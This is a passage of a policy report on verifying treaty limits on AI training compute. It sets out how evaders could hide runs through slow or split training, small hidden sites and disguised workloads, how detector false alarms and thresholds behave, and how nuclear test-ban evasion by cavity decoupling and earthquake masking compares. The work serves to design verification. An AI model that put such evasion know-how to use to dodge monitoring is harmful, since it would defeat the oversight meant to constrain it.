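A company that races its rivals might not accept a run that takes twice as long. A state that wants a banned model for military reasons could pay for more chips or simply wait. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI that helps to estimate how long an evader would be willing to train. A very long run isn't worth starting if a shorter one, begun later with better chips, better software and more money, would overtake it. The longest sensible run is

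T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. Rahman puts current growth at 1.37 times, 3 times and 3.5 times a year, which gives about four and a half months. Under a strict treaty that cut growth to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, the answer is about two years.

Even the 94-day run fits within four and a half months. Under the treaty, a disguise would have to slow training by 96 percent to push the 29-day run past two years. Because the treaty holds back everyone else, the one party that cheats loses less by training slowly, so the slowdowns measured so far probably wouldn't deter a determined state.

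A slow run carries other risks for the evader. Staff have more time to talk, inspectors have more chances to visit, and extra chips leave more purchase records. Rahman expects these risks to push evaders towards shorter runs, though not below the size that a treaty would ban.

### Splitting a run between cloud providers

An evader could also divide a run into pieces that each look too small to matter. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit. A customer might partly train a model with one cloud company, then move the weights to the next. Or it might rent chips from several companies at once and have the groups of chips exchange updates over the internet.

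Under one proposal, cloud companies would check customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body under consistent customer codes. The first stage of detection would compare each job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with set limits. A job above all three limits would count as training, and a job above any one would count as potential training. The second stage would add up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passed the legal limit, inspectors would investigate further.

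For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs from 10^24 FLOP, because one run could be split into many jobs. They argue that disguise doesn't help a customer stay under the limits, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the compute that training needs. The argument is sound for total compute, but the threshold catches training by flagging almost every large job. At the H100 speed used earlier, 1,000 chips pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, whether they train a model or answer customers' questions. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and assume that only a few companies would be affected.

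Nobody has tried the scheme on real cloud records. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run and that they will share information, across rival jurisdictions if necessary. It also needs a way to recognise a customer who uses different names. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, agree that the volume and destination of a job's traffic might expose a split run, but expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information. They also warn that progress on identity checks and workload monitoring has been too slow.

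Seferis and Fist name one case where their method would fail: training that needs almost no communication between the pieces. They thought frontier models were unlikely to be trained this way, partly because the experiments they knew of used only four servers. Developers have since done such training on far more servers.

### How far training across sites has got

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation spreads a run over several of its own sites, while in decentralised training many independent contributors pool their chips, ideally with nobody in charge. Frontier developers already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several datacenters, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. NVIDIA reports training a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 chips in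 two datacenters some 1,000 km apart, at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site.

Companies have a lawful reason to spread training across several sites, because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. A verifier therefore can't treat training across sites as suspicious in itself, and has to add up the compute of all participating sites. This is feasible if the sites are large and registered, because the verifier can find them with power meters and satellites.

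Decentralised runs are much smaller. The table estimates their size by counting 6 FLOP per weight per token, as for any training run.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Growth needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 x 10^22 | 170 times |
| Psyche Consilience, at an early checkpoint | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 x 10^23 | 35 times |
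| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 x 10^23 | 21 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 x 10^22 | 390 times |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs, and it produced a respectable model. *Covenant-72B* reports that the model scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama-2-70B, which trained in an ordinary datacenter on nearly twice as many tokens. The model did somewhat worse than Llama-2-70B on several other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The run used up to 20 groups of at least eight B200 chips. Each group computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1.

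Pluralis-8B is a small model, but its training used less specialised hardware. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, trained it in 40 days. Contributors joined and left during the run, which reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. Most monitoring proposals exclude consumer cards. But at that speed, the network would need about 36 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

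Whether these methods threaten a treaty therefore depends on where the limit is. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and others would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP, only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times that compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously the sceptical view that, if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

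### A simulated run on hidden sites

Rahman, who also co-wrote the study of chip counters, simulated how much hardware an evader would need. The draft agreement would require registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the simulated evader keeps every site at or below that size. The sites have 100-megabit internet connections and can train for up to two years. A site that small is hard to find from outside because 16 H100s draw at most about 11 kilowatts.

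| Size of run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent size of an efficient run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 x 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 x 10^24 |
| 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 x 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 x 10^25 |

The first row exceeds its target because two sites are slightly more than it needs.

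The last column falls behind for two reasons. First, copies of the model that train apart drift in different directions, and averaging many of them wastes some of the work. Rahman deducts this loss before counting a run's size. Second, a small site has only enough memory for a small model. In the three larger runs, the evader therefore trains a model of 160 to 250 billion weights on far more text than suits its size, and the model learns less from each extra token. At 10^26 FLOP, the resulting model is only about as good as one from an efficient run a fifth as large. The hidden run would also occupy about 75,000 chips for two years, roughly 19 times the chip-days of the 29-day run.

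These figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion weights, and the simulation goes up to 250 times as many copies. It also assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of different tokens to train on. The estimates near 10^24 and 10^25 are therefore more reliable than the one at 10^26.

### What would reveal a split run

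Seferis and Fist expect the traffic between the pieces of a split training run to reveal it, while Rahman rates internet monitoring as nearly useless. They differ mostly because they assume the chips are in different places. A cloud company can record which of its customers' jobs exchange data, and a large training job normally has little reason to send anything outside. Rahman's evader owns its sites and places them among ordinary internet users. For a 10^25 FLOP run, each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average speed of an American home connection, and encryption hides the content. The regular timing of the traffic is also a weak clue, because INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes and, according to Kryś and colleagues, an operator could probably mask the pattern.

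Splitting a run doesn't change what each chip does. A site of 8 or 16 chips is close to the size at which Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked best, so the detector would probably still recognise the work as training. But nobody reads the counters at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Rahman therefore puts more weight on finding the chips and the people, and judges the possible measures as follows.

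| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are fairly concrete. A split run needs more hardware than a central one, so it is harder to assemble if a registry covers most chips. It also needs people to install and repair equipment at dozens or thousands of sites, and any of those people could report it. Bandwidth caps would work in principle, since cutting the connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second in the simulation raises the price of a 10^25 run from $31 million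 to $2.8 billion. But they would drastically slow everyone's internet, so Rahman advises against them.

The draft agreement defines a cluster only by its computing speed, which leaves a gap that a memory limit would close. Fifty older A100 chips stay under the speed limit of 16 H100s but have more than three times as much memory, so they can train a larger model. If sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, also had to register, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about 50 percent more.

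The public decentralised runs would be easier to trace than a secret one. Covenant-72B coordinated its contributors through a blockchain, whose records show at least 70 participants. They passed their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an internet company that a court could order to stop providing it. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers want to remove such central points, which would leave no single place to switch a run off. A state running its own hidden sites would avoid public records, but inspectors who found one site might find evidence there of the others. The newest training methods can continue after losing a site, so the inspectors would have to visit the others at about the same time.

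## False alarms, alarm thresholds and the size of a run

Inspectors can visit only a few sites at a time, so a verifier has to decide which alarms justify a visit. Seismologists looking for explosions have the same problem, because they must screen tens of thousands of earthquakes each year to find very few explosions. Banned training runs should also be rare, so most alarms would be false even with a good detector.

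### Why most flags would be false

Suppose a verifier applies the detector built by Rahman and Tajdari to a site with 100,000 chips. With 30-second windows, each chip gets 2,880 verdicts a day, so the site gets 288 million. The detector wrongly flags 3.06 percent of permitted work, so a site doing only permitted work would raise about 8.8 million false flags a day.

If 1,000 of the chips are secretly training, the detector flags about 989 of them at any moment, along with about 3,030 of the 99,000 lawful chips, so only about one flagged chip in four is training. If only one site in a hundred hides such a run, about one flag in 310 across all 100 sites is real.

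The detector's probability scores are misleading for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and permitted work equal weight when they built the detector, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a chip is training only where the two are equally common. Where 1 percent of chips are training, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 percent. A verifier has to make this correction before acting on any chip's score, but it can only guess how common cheating is.

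### Counting flags across a site

The verifier can do much better by ignoring individual flags and asking whether the site has more of them than usual. Let N be the number of chips, f the false-alarm rate, d the detection rate and M the number of chips secretly training. The number of chips flagged at one moment is then, on average,

N × f + M × (d − f)

The second term contains d − f, and not just d, because each training chip replaces a lawful one that the detector would sometimes have flagged anyway. If mistakes on different chips were independent, like separate coin tosses, the count at a lawful site would typically stray from its average by

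√(N × f × (1 − f))

For 100,000 chips this gives about 3,060 flags, give or take 55. A hidden run on 1,000 chips adds about 960, more than 17 times the usual fluctuation, so the verifier would easily detect it. A verifier that accepts one false alarm in a thousand checks could set the alarm at 170 flags above the expected number. A run on about 180 chips would add that many on average.

The mistakes on different chips aren't independent. A company may serve one model on thousands of chips, all running the same program with the same settings. If the detector misreads that program on one chip, it will probably misread it on the others. The correlation ρ is 0 if the mistakes on two chips in the same service are unrelated and 1 if the detector always gets both right or both wrong. When services have m chips each, the typical fluctuation grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ). The table gives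 the result for 100 services of 1,000 chips.

| Correlation ρ | Typical fluctuation in flagged chips | Flags added by a hidden 1,000-chip run, as a multiple of the fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 17.6 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 550 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 0.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 is enough to hide the run. In the last row, the detector misclassifies about three whole services at any given time, and each looks exactly like a hidden run on 1,000 chips.

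Nobody has measured ρ at a real site, but mistakes this uniform do happen. One of the two published detectors that Kimpson tried flagged all of the lawful prompt-reading, and a verifier could not have predicted this from either detector. Waiting doesn't help much either, because the detector may misread a service for the same reason day after day, so a month's 86,400 verdicts on one misread service are closer to a single mistake than to 86,400 separate ones.

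A workable test therefore has to compare each service with its own past. That takes more data than a false-alarm rate from a laboratory:

- The verifier needs verdicts from periods when it knows the site wasn't secretly training, long enough to include quiet weekends, busy days and the launch of new models.
- It needs to know which chips belong to the same service, so that it can measure how their mistakes cluster.
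- It needs to know how much lawful training the site does, because the detector is right to flag fine-tuning and small experiments.

The operator controls the site while the verifier collects these recordings, and could run some training during the supposedly clean periods. The verifier would then treat the run as normal. Kimpson's check failed in this way after only 90 seconds of contamination, so inspectors would have to witness the recordings. No commercial operator appears to have published data of this kind.

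### Adding up evidence over time

Kimpson and colleagues developed a method for combining verdicts over time and tested it on the simulated site meter described earlier. Their detector splits five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames and looks for a cycle that persists from frame to frame, even if its frequency drifts. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of recordings without a large run, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training. But there are 288 five-minute recordings in a day, so a site with no large run would still set off about three false alarms daily.

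To combine the recordings, the researchers first compare each one's score with the scores of 5,000 recordings from simulated innocent sites. The share that scored at least as high, p, is small when the new recording looks suspicious. They convert it into

e = 1 / (2 × √p)

and multiply the e-values of successive recordings together, raising an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording with p = 0.01 has an e-value of 5, so five of these in a row are enough. For an innocent site, e averages 1, and the product has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever passing 1,000. That guarantee holds however long the verifier watches, so it can stop and act at any time without having chosen the date in advance.

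In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the method raised three false alarms, about as many as the design allows. The best disguise the researchers found was to vary the amount of work in each training step at random. This hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the method still caught 44 percent of such runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. The operator also needed 93 percent more compute to train a small model equally well. Longer monitoring wouldn't have caught most of the runs that escaped, because the product didn't tend to grow for those runs.

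The guarantee fails if innocent recordings keep looking suspicious for the same reason. If a lawful service always scores among the top 10 percent of innocent recordings, each e-value is about 1.6, and the product passes 1,000 after 16 recordings, or 80 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such services may well exist. Batch inference can follow a regular cycle, and on an A100 the chip's power management produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. They suggest listing known cycles for each site, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves. However, an operator who knew the list could slow its training to match a listed cycle. They also say a real verifier should set its threshold from the site's own training-free data.

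### What "no false alarms" proves

A trial may produce no false alarms only because it was too short. If the true false alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives the highest plausible rate, which is roughly 3 divided by n.

Gargiulo and Kulp had 420 recordings of permitted work, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI programs. The rule they added to catch mixed LoRA training relabelled none of them as training. If the recordings were independent, that would show only that the rule's false-alarm rate is below about 0.7 percent. On 100,000 chips, a rate of 0.7 percent would still mean 700 extra false flags at any moment.

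The recordings aren't independent, though. They cover 17 models and 25 other programs, each recorded ten times, and ten recordings of one program give the verifier little more information than one. If each program counts once, the bound rises to about 7 percent. For the 17 inference models alone it is 16 percent.

The zero was also guaranteed, because Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold on these same 420 recordings. In the fairer test in their appendix, which held some recordings back, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the detector that had seen no disguises, 1.4 points for the one tested on an unfamiliar model, and the 2.5 points mentioned earlier for the one tested on an unfamiliar disguise. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is 600 to 2,500 more false flags at any moment. A verifier should use these figures rather than the zero.

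Kimpson's monitor for undeclared work raised no alarms during 28 minutes of text generation, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. Its single false alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, 100,000 idle chips would produce about 12,000 false alarms an hour.

Combining several windows before raising an alarm prevents fewer false alarms when the windows overlap. Kimpson set the threshold to flag about 5 percent of approved windows. If the windows were independent, at least three in five would be flagged by chance only 0.12 percent of the time. But each five-second window started one second after the last, so neighbouring windows shared four-fifths of their data and tended to be wrong together.

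Testing can't show that a detector that checks single chips has a low enough false-alarm rate. To show that it raises less than one false flag a day on 100,000 chips with five-second windows, the verifier would need about 5.2 billion independent windows without a false flag. The whole site would produce that many windows in three days, but they wouldn't be independent.

### Where to set the alarm

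A verifier that gets too many alarms can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more training. The table shows this tradeoff for the 100,000-chip site, assuming that the correlation is 0.1, the verifier checks once a day and the counts follow a bell curve.

| Alarm when flags exceed the usual number by | False alarms | Chance of catching a hidden 1,000-chip run in one check |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 58 a year | 77% |
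| 1,100 | 8 a year | 40% |
| 1,640 | One every two years | 11% |

A hidden run on 5,000 chips would add about 4,800 flags and set off the alarm at any of these thresholds, so the choice of threshold matters mostly for smaller runs. How much those runs matter depends on the treaty's limit. At the H100 speed used earlier, 1,000 chips need about nine and a half months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier enforcing that limit would have many chances to catch them. If each day's count were unrelated to the last, even the strictest threshold would catch the run within a month 97 percent of the time. In practice the same services are misread day after day, so the daily counts are related and the verifier can't rely on that figure.

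The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed run is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the verifier should act whenever the corrected probability of training is above 1 percent. If the two are equally harmful, it should act only above 50 percent. This is why Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set a lower threshold than a cloud company. Missing one important run can defeat a treaty's purpose, while a false alarm usually just leads the verifier to ask a question. A cloud company may lose a customer if it suspends an account by mistake, while society at large bears most of the harm from a run it misses.

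A verifier can also combine a low threshold with a second, independent check. If the second check wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a hundred, the 58 alarms a year in the first row would fall to about one every two years. But the same service may set off both checks. For example, processing long prompts could produce readings similar to training on both a power sensor and a network meter. Recomputing the declared work would be a better second check because it doesn't depend on what the work looks like from outside.

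Thresholds can also be fragile. Kimpson trained an ordinary detector on examples of training and applied the same 5 percent rule. Because 98.8 percent of the approved windows scored exactly zero, the threshold came out at zero, and a vote for training from one of the detector's 500 decision trees was enough to flag a window. The detector worked on the test day, but a small change in lawful work could have set it off. The check for undeclared work had a threshold of 0.629, and the hidden training that came closest to escaping scored 0.658. Recalculating the threshold from random resamples of the approved recordings raised it by up to 0.012, which left little margin against an operator who kept improving the disguise.

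### From training to a violation

A correct alarm proves that chips are training, which is usually legal. To show a violation, the verifier has to estimate the size of the run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the standard formula, which it proposes that cloud companies apply to each customer:

FLOP = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a treaty bans runs above 5 x 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier establishes that 50,000 chips spent 30 days on one training run. That is 1.3 x 10^11 chip-seconds. If each chip did between 3 and 6 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or roughly 30 to 60 percent of an H100's peak, the run used between 3.9 and 7.8 x 10^25 FLOP. The limit lies inside that range, so the verifier can't tell whether the operator broke the rule, even though it knows exactly how many chips the run used and for how long.

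Nearly all of the error in estimating a run's size comes from the speed of the chips. A verifier can count chips from a register and use an electricity meter to tell how long they ran, but Baker and colleagues note that there is no simple way to work out an AI chip's rate of computation from outside. They report utilization from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Utilization is more predictable in training, where developers commonly reach about 50 percent, but it still differs by a factor of two between good and poor engineering.

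The definition of a FLOP adds to the uncertainty. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory, then recalculate them in the backward pass. Model FLOP exclude these repeated operations, while hardware FLOP include them. Energy use reflects hardware FLOP, but the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token is for model FLOP. If a treaty didn't specify which it meant, both sides would have a reason to claim they were right.

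Existing law mostly avoids the problem by relying on what companies report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on the unverified assumption that training compute can be reliably measured or reported.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the estimate from outside, and each creates its own false alarms or loopholes:

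- The verifier can assume that the operator works efficiently and check whether the declared work fills the chips' time. An honest but inefficient operator would fail this check. If the verifier assumes 5 x 10^14 FLOP per second and the chips really manage 3.5 x 10^14, the declared run accounts for only 70 percent of the chip-hours, and the other 30 percent looks like hidden work.
- It can estimate the operations from the energy used, but the same energy can pay for different amounts of different jobs. Say the readings show that one server did either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and that another did 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units from each server, as if each had done the job it is worse at. In fact it gives each server the job it is better at, and so does as much work again in secret. Even the tightest limit that Kimpson and colleagues derived, 5.9 percent of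 an A100's capacity, would leave room for about 7.6 x 10^24 hidden FLOP if it also held for 50,000 H100s over 30 days. That is 15 percent of the treaty's limit.
- It can compare each chip's physical signature with that of the declared work, and count the chip-hours that match. The count would mislead the verifier if an operator found a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature.

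Baker and colleagues propose giving an inefficient operator technical help so that it reaches the speed the verifier assumes. This help would also transfer valuable engineering knowledge, possibly to a rival state, so they suggest that the operator could pay for it out of what it saves.

New chips could make outside estimates unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to count the operations behind every intermediate result. Each result would carry its count as a "receipt", and an auditor could add up the receipts from the random starting weights to the finished model. This would work for a run split among many sites, as long as all of them had such chips, but it would not cover the chips that companies already own.

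### Margins, deadlines and the cost of being wrong

Until chips can record how many operations they perform, a treaty needs a margin around its limit. In the example, the verifier can be sure that the run is legal until about day 19, when the fastest plausible chips would reach 5 x 10^25 FLOP. It can be sure of a violation only after about day 39, when even the slowest plausible chips would have passed that limit. American estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests had the same kind of uncertainty.

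The treaty's drafters decide who bears the burden of those 20 days. If the verifier acts only when a violation is certain, an efficient operator can train up to twice the limit without penalty. If it acts whenever a violation is possible, an inefficient operator has to stop at half the limit. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by setting the limit in chip-days, which a verifier can measure, with a fixed conversion for each type of chip. For example, a limit of 960,000 H100 chip-days would keep every run within it below 5 x 10^25 FLOP at the assumed speeds. This would be as hard on inefficient operators as acting on possible violations, but they would know in advance what they were allowed to do.

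The verifier also has to finish its inquiry before the run ends, because an operator can copy a finished model onto a few drives. If the verifier starts when the highest estimate reaches half the limit, on about day 10, it has at least another 10 days. Bigger clusters and lower limits leave less time. 100,000 chips running at 6 x 10^14 FLOP per second each reach 10^25 FLOP in less than two days. No verifier could complete an inspection that fast, so a treaty with a limit that low would have to require operators to declare large runs before starting them.

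Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond to ambiguous evidence in escalating steps. It would begin by asking for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those some arms-control treaties set up. It could then investigate one site more closely, for example by sampling more of its chips, and ask for more information than its tests normally release, even asking to let inspectors read the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the inquiry. They also propose partial penalties, because an operator could otherwise commit many violations that were each too ambiguous to punish.

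The honest operator bears most of the cost of a false alarm. Baker and colleagues elsewhere assume a price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, pausing a 100,000-chip site wastes $4.8 million of chip time a day, not counting the harm to customers who lose service. The closer inspections also put code and customer data at risk, and a rival could provoke them to slow a competitor. A treaty could make the accusing side pay for a pause that turned up nothing. That would discourage careless accusations, but it might also make a verifier hesitate during the few days when a real run could still be stopped.

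## Hidden nuclear tests and disputed events

Test-ban monitoring has a long history of suspected cheating and disputed accusations. The two main ways to hide an underground nuclear test are to weaken its seismic waves or to set off the bomb when waves from an earthquake will cover them.

### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

When a bomb packed tightly into rock explodes, it crushes and cracks the rock around it, sending out strong seismic waves. Decoupling means setting off the bomb in the middle of a large cavity instead. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it pushes on them with less force. If the pressure is low enough, the walls spring back without breaking, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves.

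The United States used a salt dome in Mississippi to measure how much a cavity weakens the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion. In October 1964 it set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion in firm contact with the salt, which left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In December 1966 it set off Sterling, a 380-ton nuclear explosion, inside that cavity. Sterling's seismic waves resembled those of an explosion about 70 times smaller, or roughly five tons.

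That factor of 70 is the largest on record, according to a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences report summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The same report gives an expected reduction of only 20 to 40 times in harder rock. The reduction also depends on the shape of the cavity. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities where the reduction was only 5 to 10 times.

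Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton test needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The required volume grows in proportion to the yield, and the other rows of this table follow from that.

| Yield | Cavity radius | Rock to remove | Apparent yield in salt | Apparent yield in hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 9 m | 9,000 tons | 1.4 tons | 2.5–5 tons |
| 1 kiloton | 20 m | 87,000 tons | 14 tons | 25–50 tons |
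| 10 kilotons | 43 m | 870,000 tons | 140 tons | 250–500 tons |

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), says its network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons and above. In theory, a state could hide even a 10-kiloton test from it.

The digging is hard to hide. The rock from a cavity for a one-kiloton test would fill more than 4,000 lorries, and satellites can photograph the lorries and the spoil heap. The United States avoided the digging by using the hole left by the earlier Salmon explosion, but Salmon was 14 times as powerful as the test later fired in that hole, and distant stations recorded Salmon.

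The tester also has to predict the bomb's yield, because a stronger bomb than planned may break the walls and end the muffling. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, mention an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly had a yield of 500 tons. In hard rock, vaporised material can also seep up through cracks and reveal the test. Kitov expects full containment only under thick layers of salt, which few test sites have.

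A training run's power swings are easier to muffle than a nuclear explosion. The rack storage described earlier would shrink them by a factor of about 90, and any datacenter can buy such equipment openly.

### Hiding behind an earthquake

The other way to hide a test, known as masking, relies on a nearby earthquake. A 2012 report concluded that earthquakes couldn't cover up an explosion's signal, but researchers had little data to check this because few recordings contain both signals.

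Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then added them to data that a seismic array in the same state had recorded during two separate months of 2019. They ran a detector that searches for a known waveform. It found a 1.7-ton buried explosion 97 percent of the time against ordinary background noise, but only 37 percent of the time when an earthquake's signal overlapped with the explosion's. The earthquake had to occur within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 km from it, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025).

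A tester could combine muffling with earthquake masking. In salt, a fully muffled explosion of about 120 tons would produce a seismic signal like that of a 1.7-ton explosion, and an earthquake could then hide most of that signal.

The result applies to small explosions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) limits masking to cases where only one array is close enough to detect the explosion and no radioactive material leaks out. Carmichael thinks an earthquake alone is unlikely to hide a test completely. The experiment used one array in one region, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

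The detector had the same trouble with overlapping earthquakes. Its detection rate for events in a swarm fell from 92 to 16 percent, so analysts probably undercount small earthquakes when they are most frequent. That matters for outlier detection, which depends on knowing a region's ordinary earthquakes.

A datacenter operator can try to hide training by mixing it with inference, much as a bomb tester can try to hide a nuclear test behind an earthquake. The operator can run decoy inference at any time, but the tester has to wait for an earthquake.

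### The dispute over Soviet yields

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries were testing openly, so verifying the treaty meant measuring the size of explosions. Verifying a cap on training compute would likewise mean measuring the size of training runs.

Analysts estimated the yield Y, in kilotons, from the body-wave magnitude, using a formula of this form:

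mb = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The constant b is about 0.75, while a depends on the test site. American analysts knew a best for Nevada, where they knew the yields. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that lets the waves through more easily, so an explosion there registers about 0.35 magnitude units higher than an equal one in Nevada. That difference raises the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so an analyst using the Nevada formula would read a legal 150-kiloton test as about 440 kilotons.

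US intelligence agencies applied a correction, but many seismologists outside government thought it was too small. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The seismologists disagreed, because a larger correction brought the estimates within the limit. Meanwhile, the treaty stalled in the Senate amid the claims of cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts.

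The two governments then agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site. The Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan in September. Each bomb had a planned yield of between 100 and 150 kilotons. American scientists lowered a cable into a hole close to the Soviet bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from the speed at which the cable shortened, without any assumption about the mantle. Distant stations recorded the same explosion, so analysts could match a magnitude from Kazakhstan to a yield measured on site.

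The experiment supported the larger correction. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed each side to make such measurements at the other's larger tests. The treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after they signed it.

The Americans misjudged Soviet yields because they calibrated at home and applied the result abroad. A verifier of AI training would make the same mistake if it assumed that a foreign operator's chips work as fast as the verifier's own. Chip speed is uncertain by about a factor of two, which is not much less than the uncertainty over Soviet yields. The equivalent of the joint experiment would be for both sides to measure a training run of known size on the operator's own cluster.

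### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

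On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of the alleged test. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" and declined to say whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

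The CTBTO said on 6 February that its stations detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart and both far below 500 tons. It could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

The locations give the American case little support. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that the CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 km apart and both more than 100 km from the test site. That separation also doesn't fit Yeaw's account of a single explosion. But the coordinates are rough, because only the Kazakh station recorded the events. With one station, analysts have to estimate the direction of the source from the way the waves arrive, and at 720 km an error of five degrees moves the estimated location by about 60 km.

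NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that has monitored nuclear tests for more than 50 years, analysed the recording independently. It found strong P waves compared with S waves, which can indicate an explosion. It added that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the observations come from one station, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a test. The event was too small for the other main method of telling explosions from earthquakes, which needs measurable surface waves.

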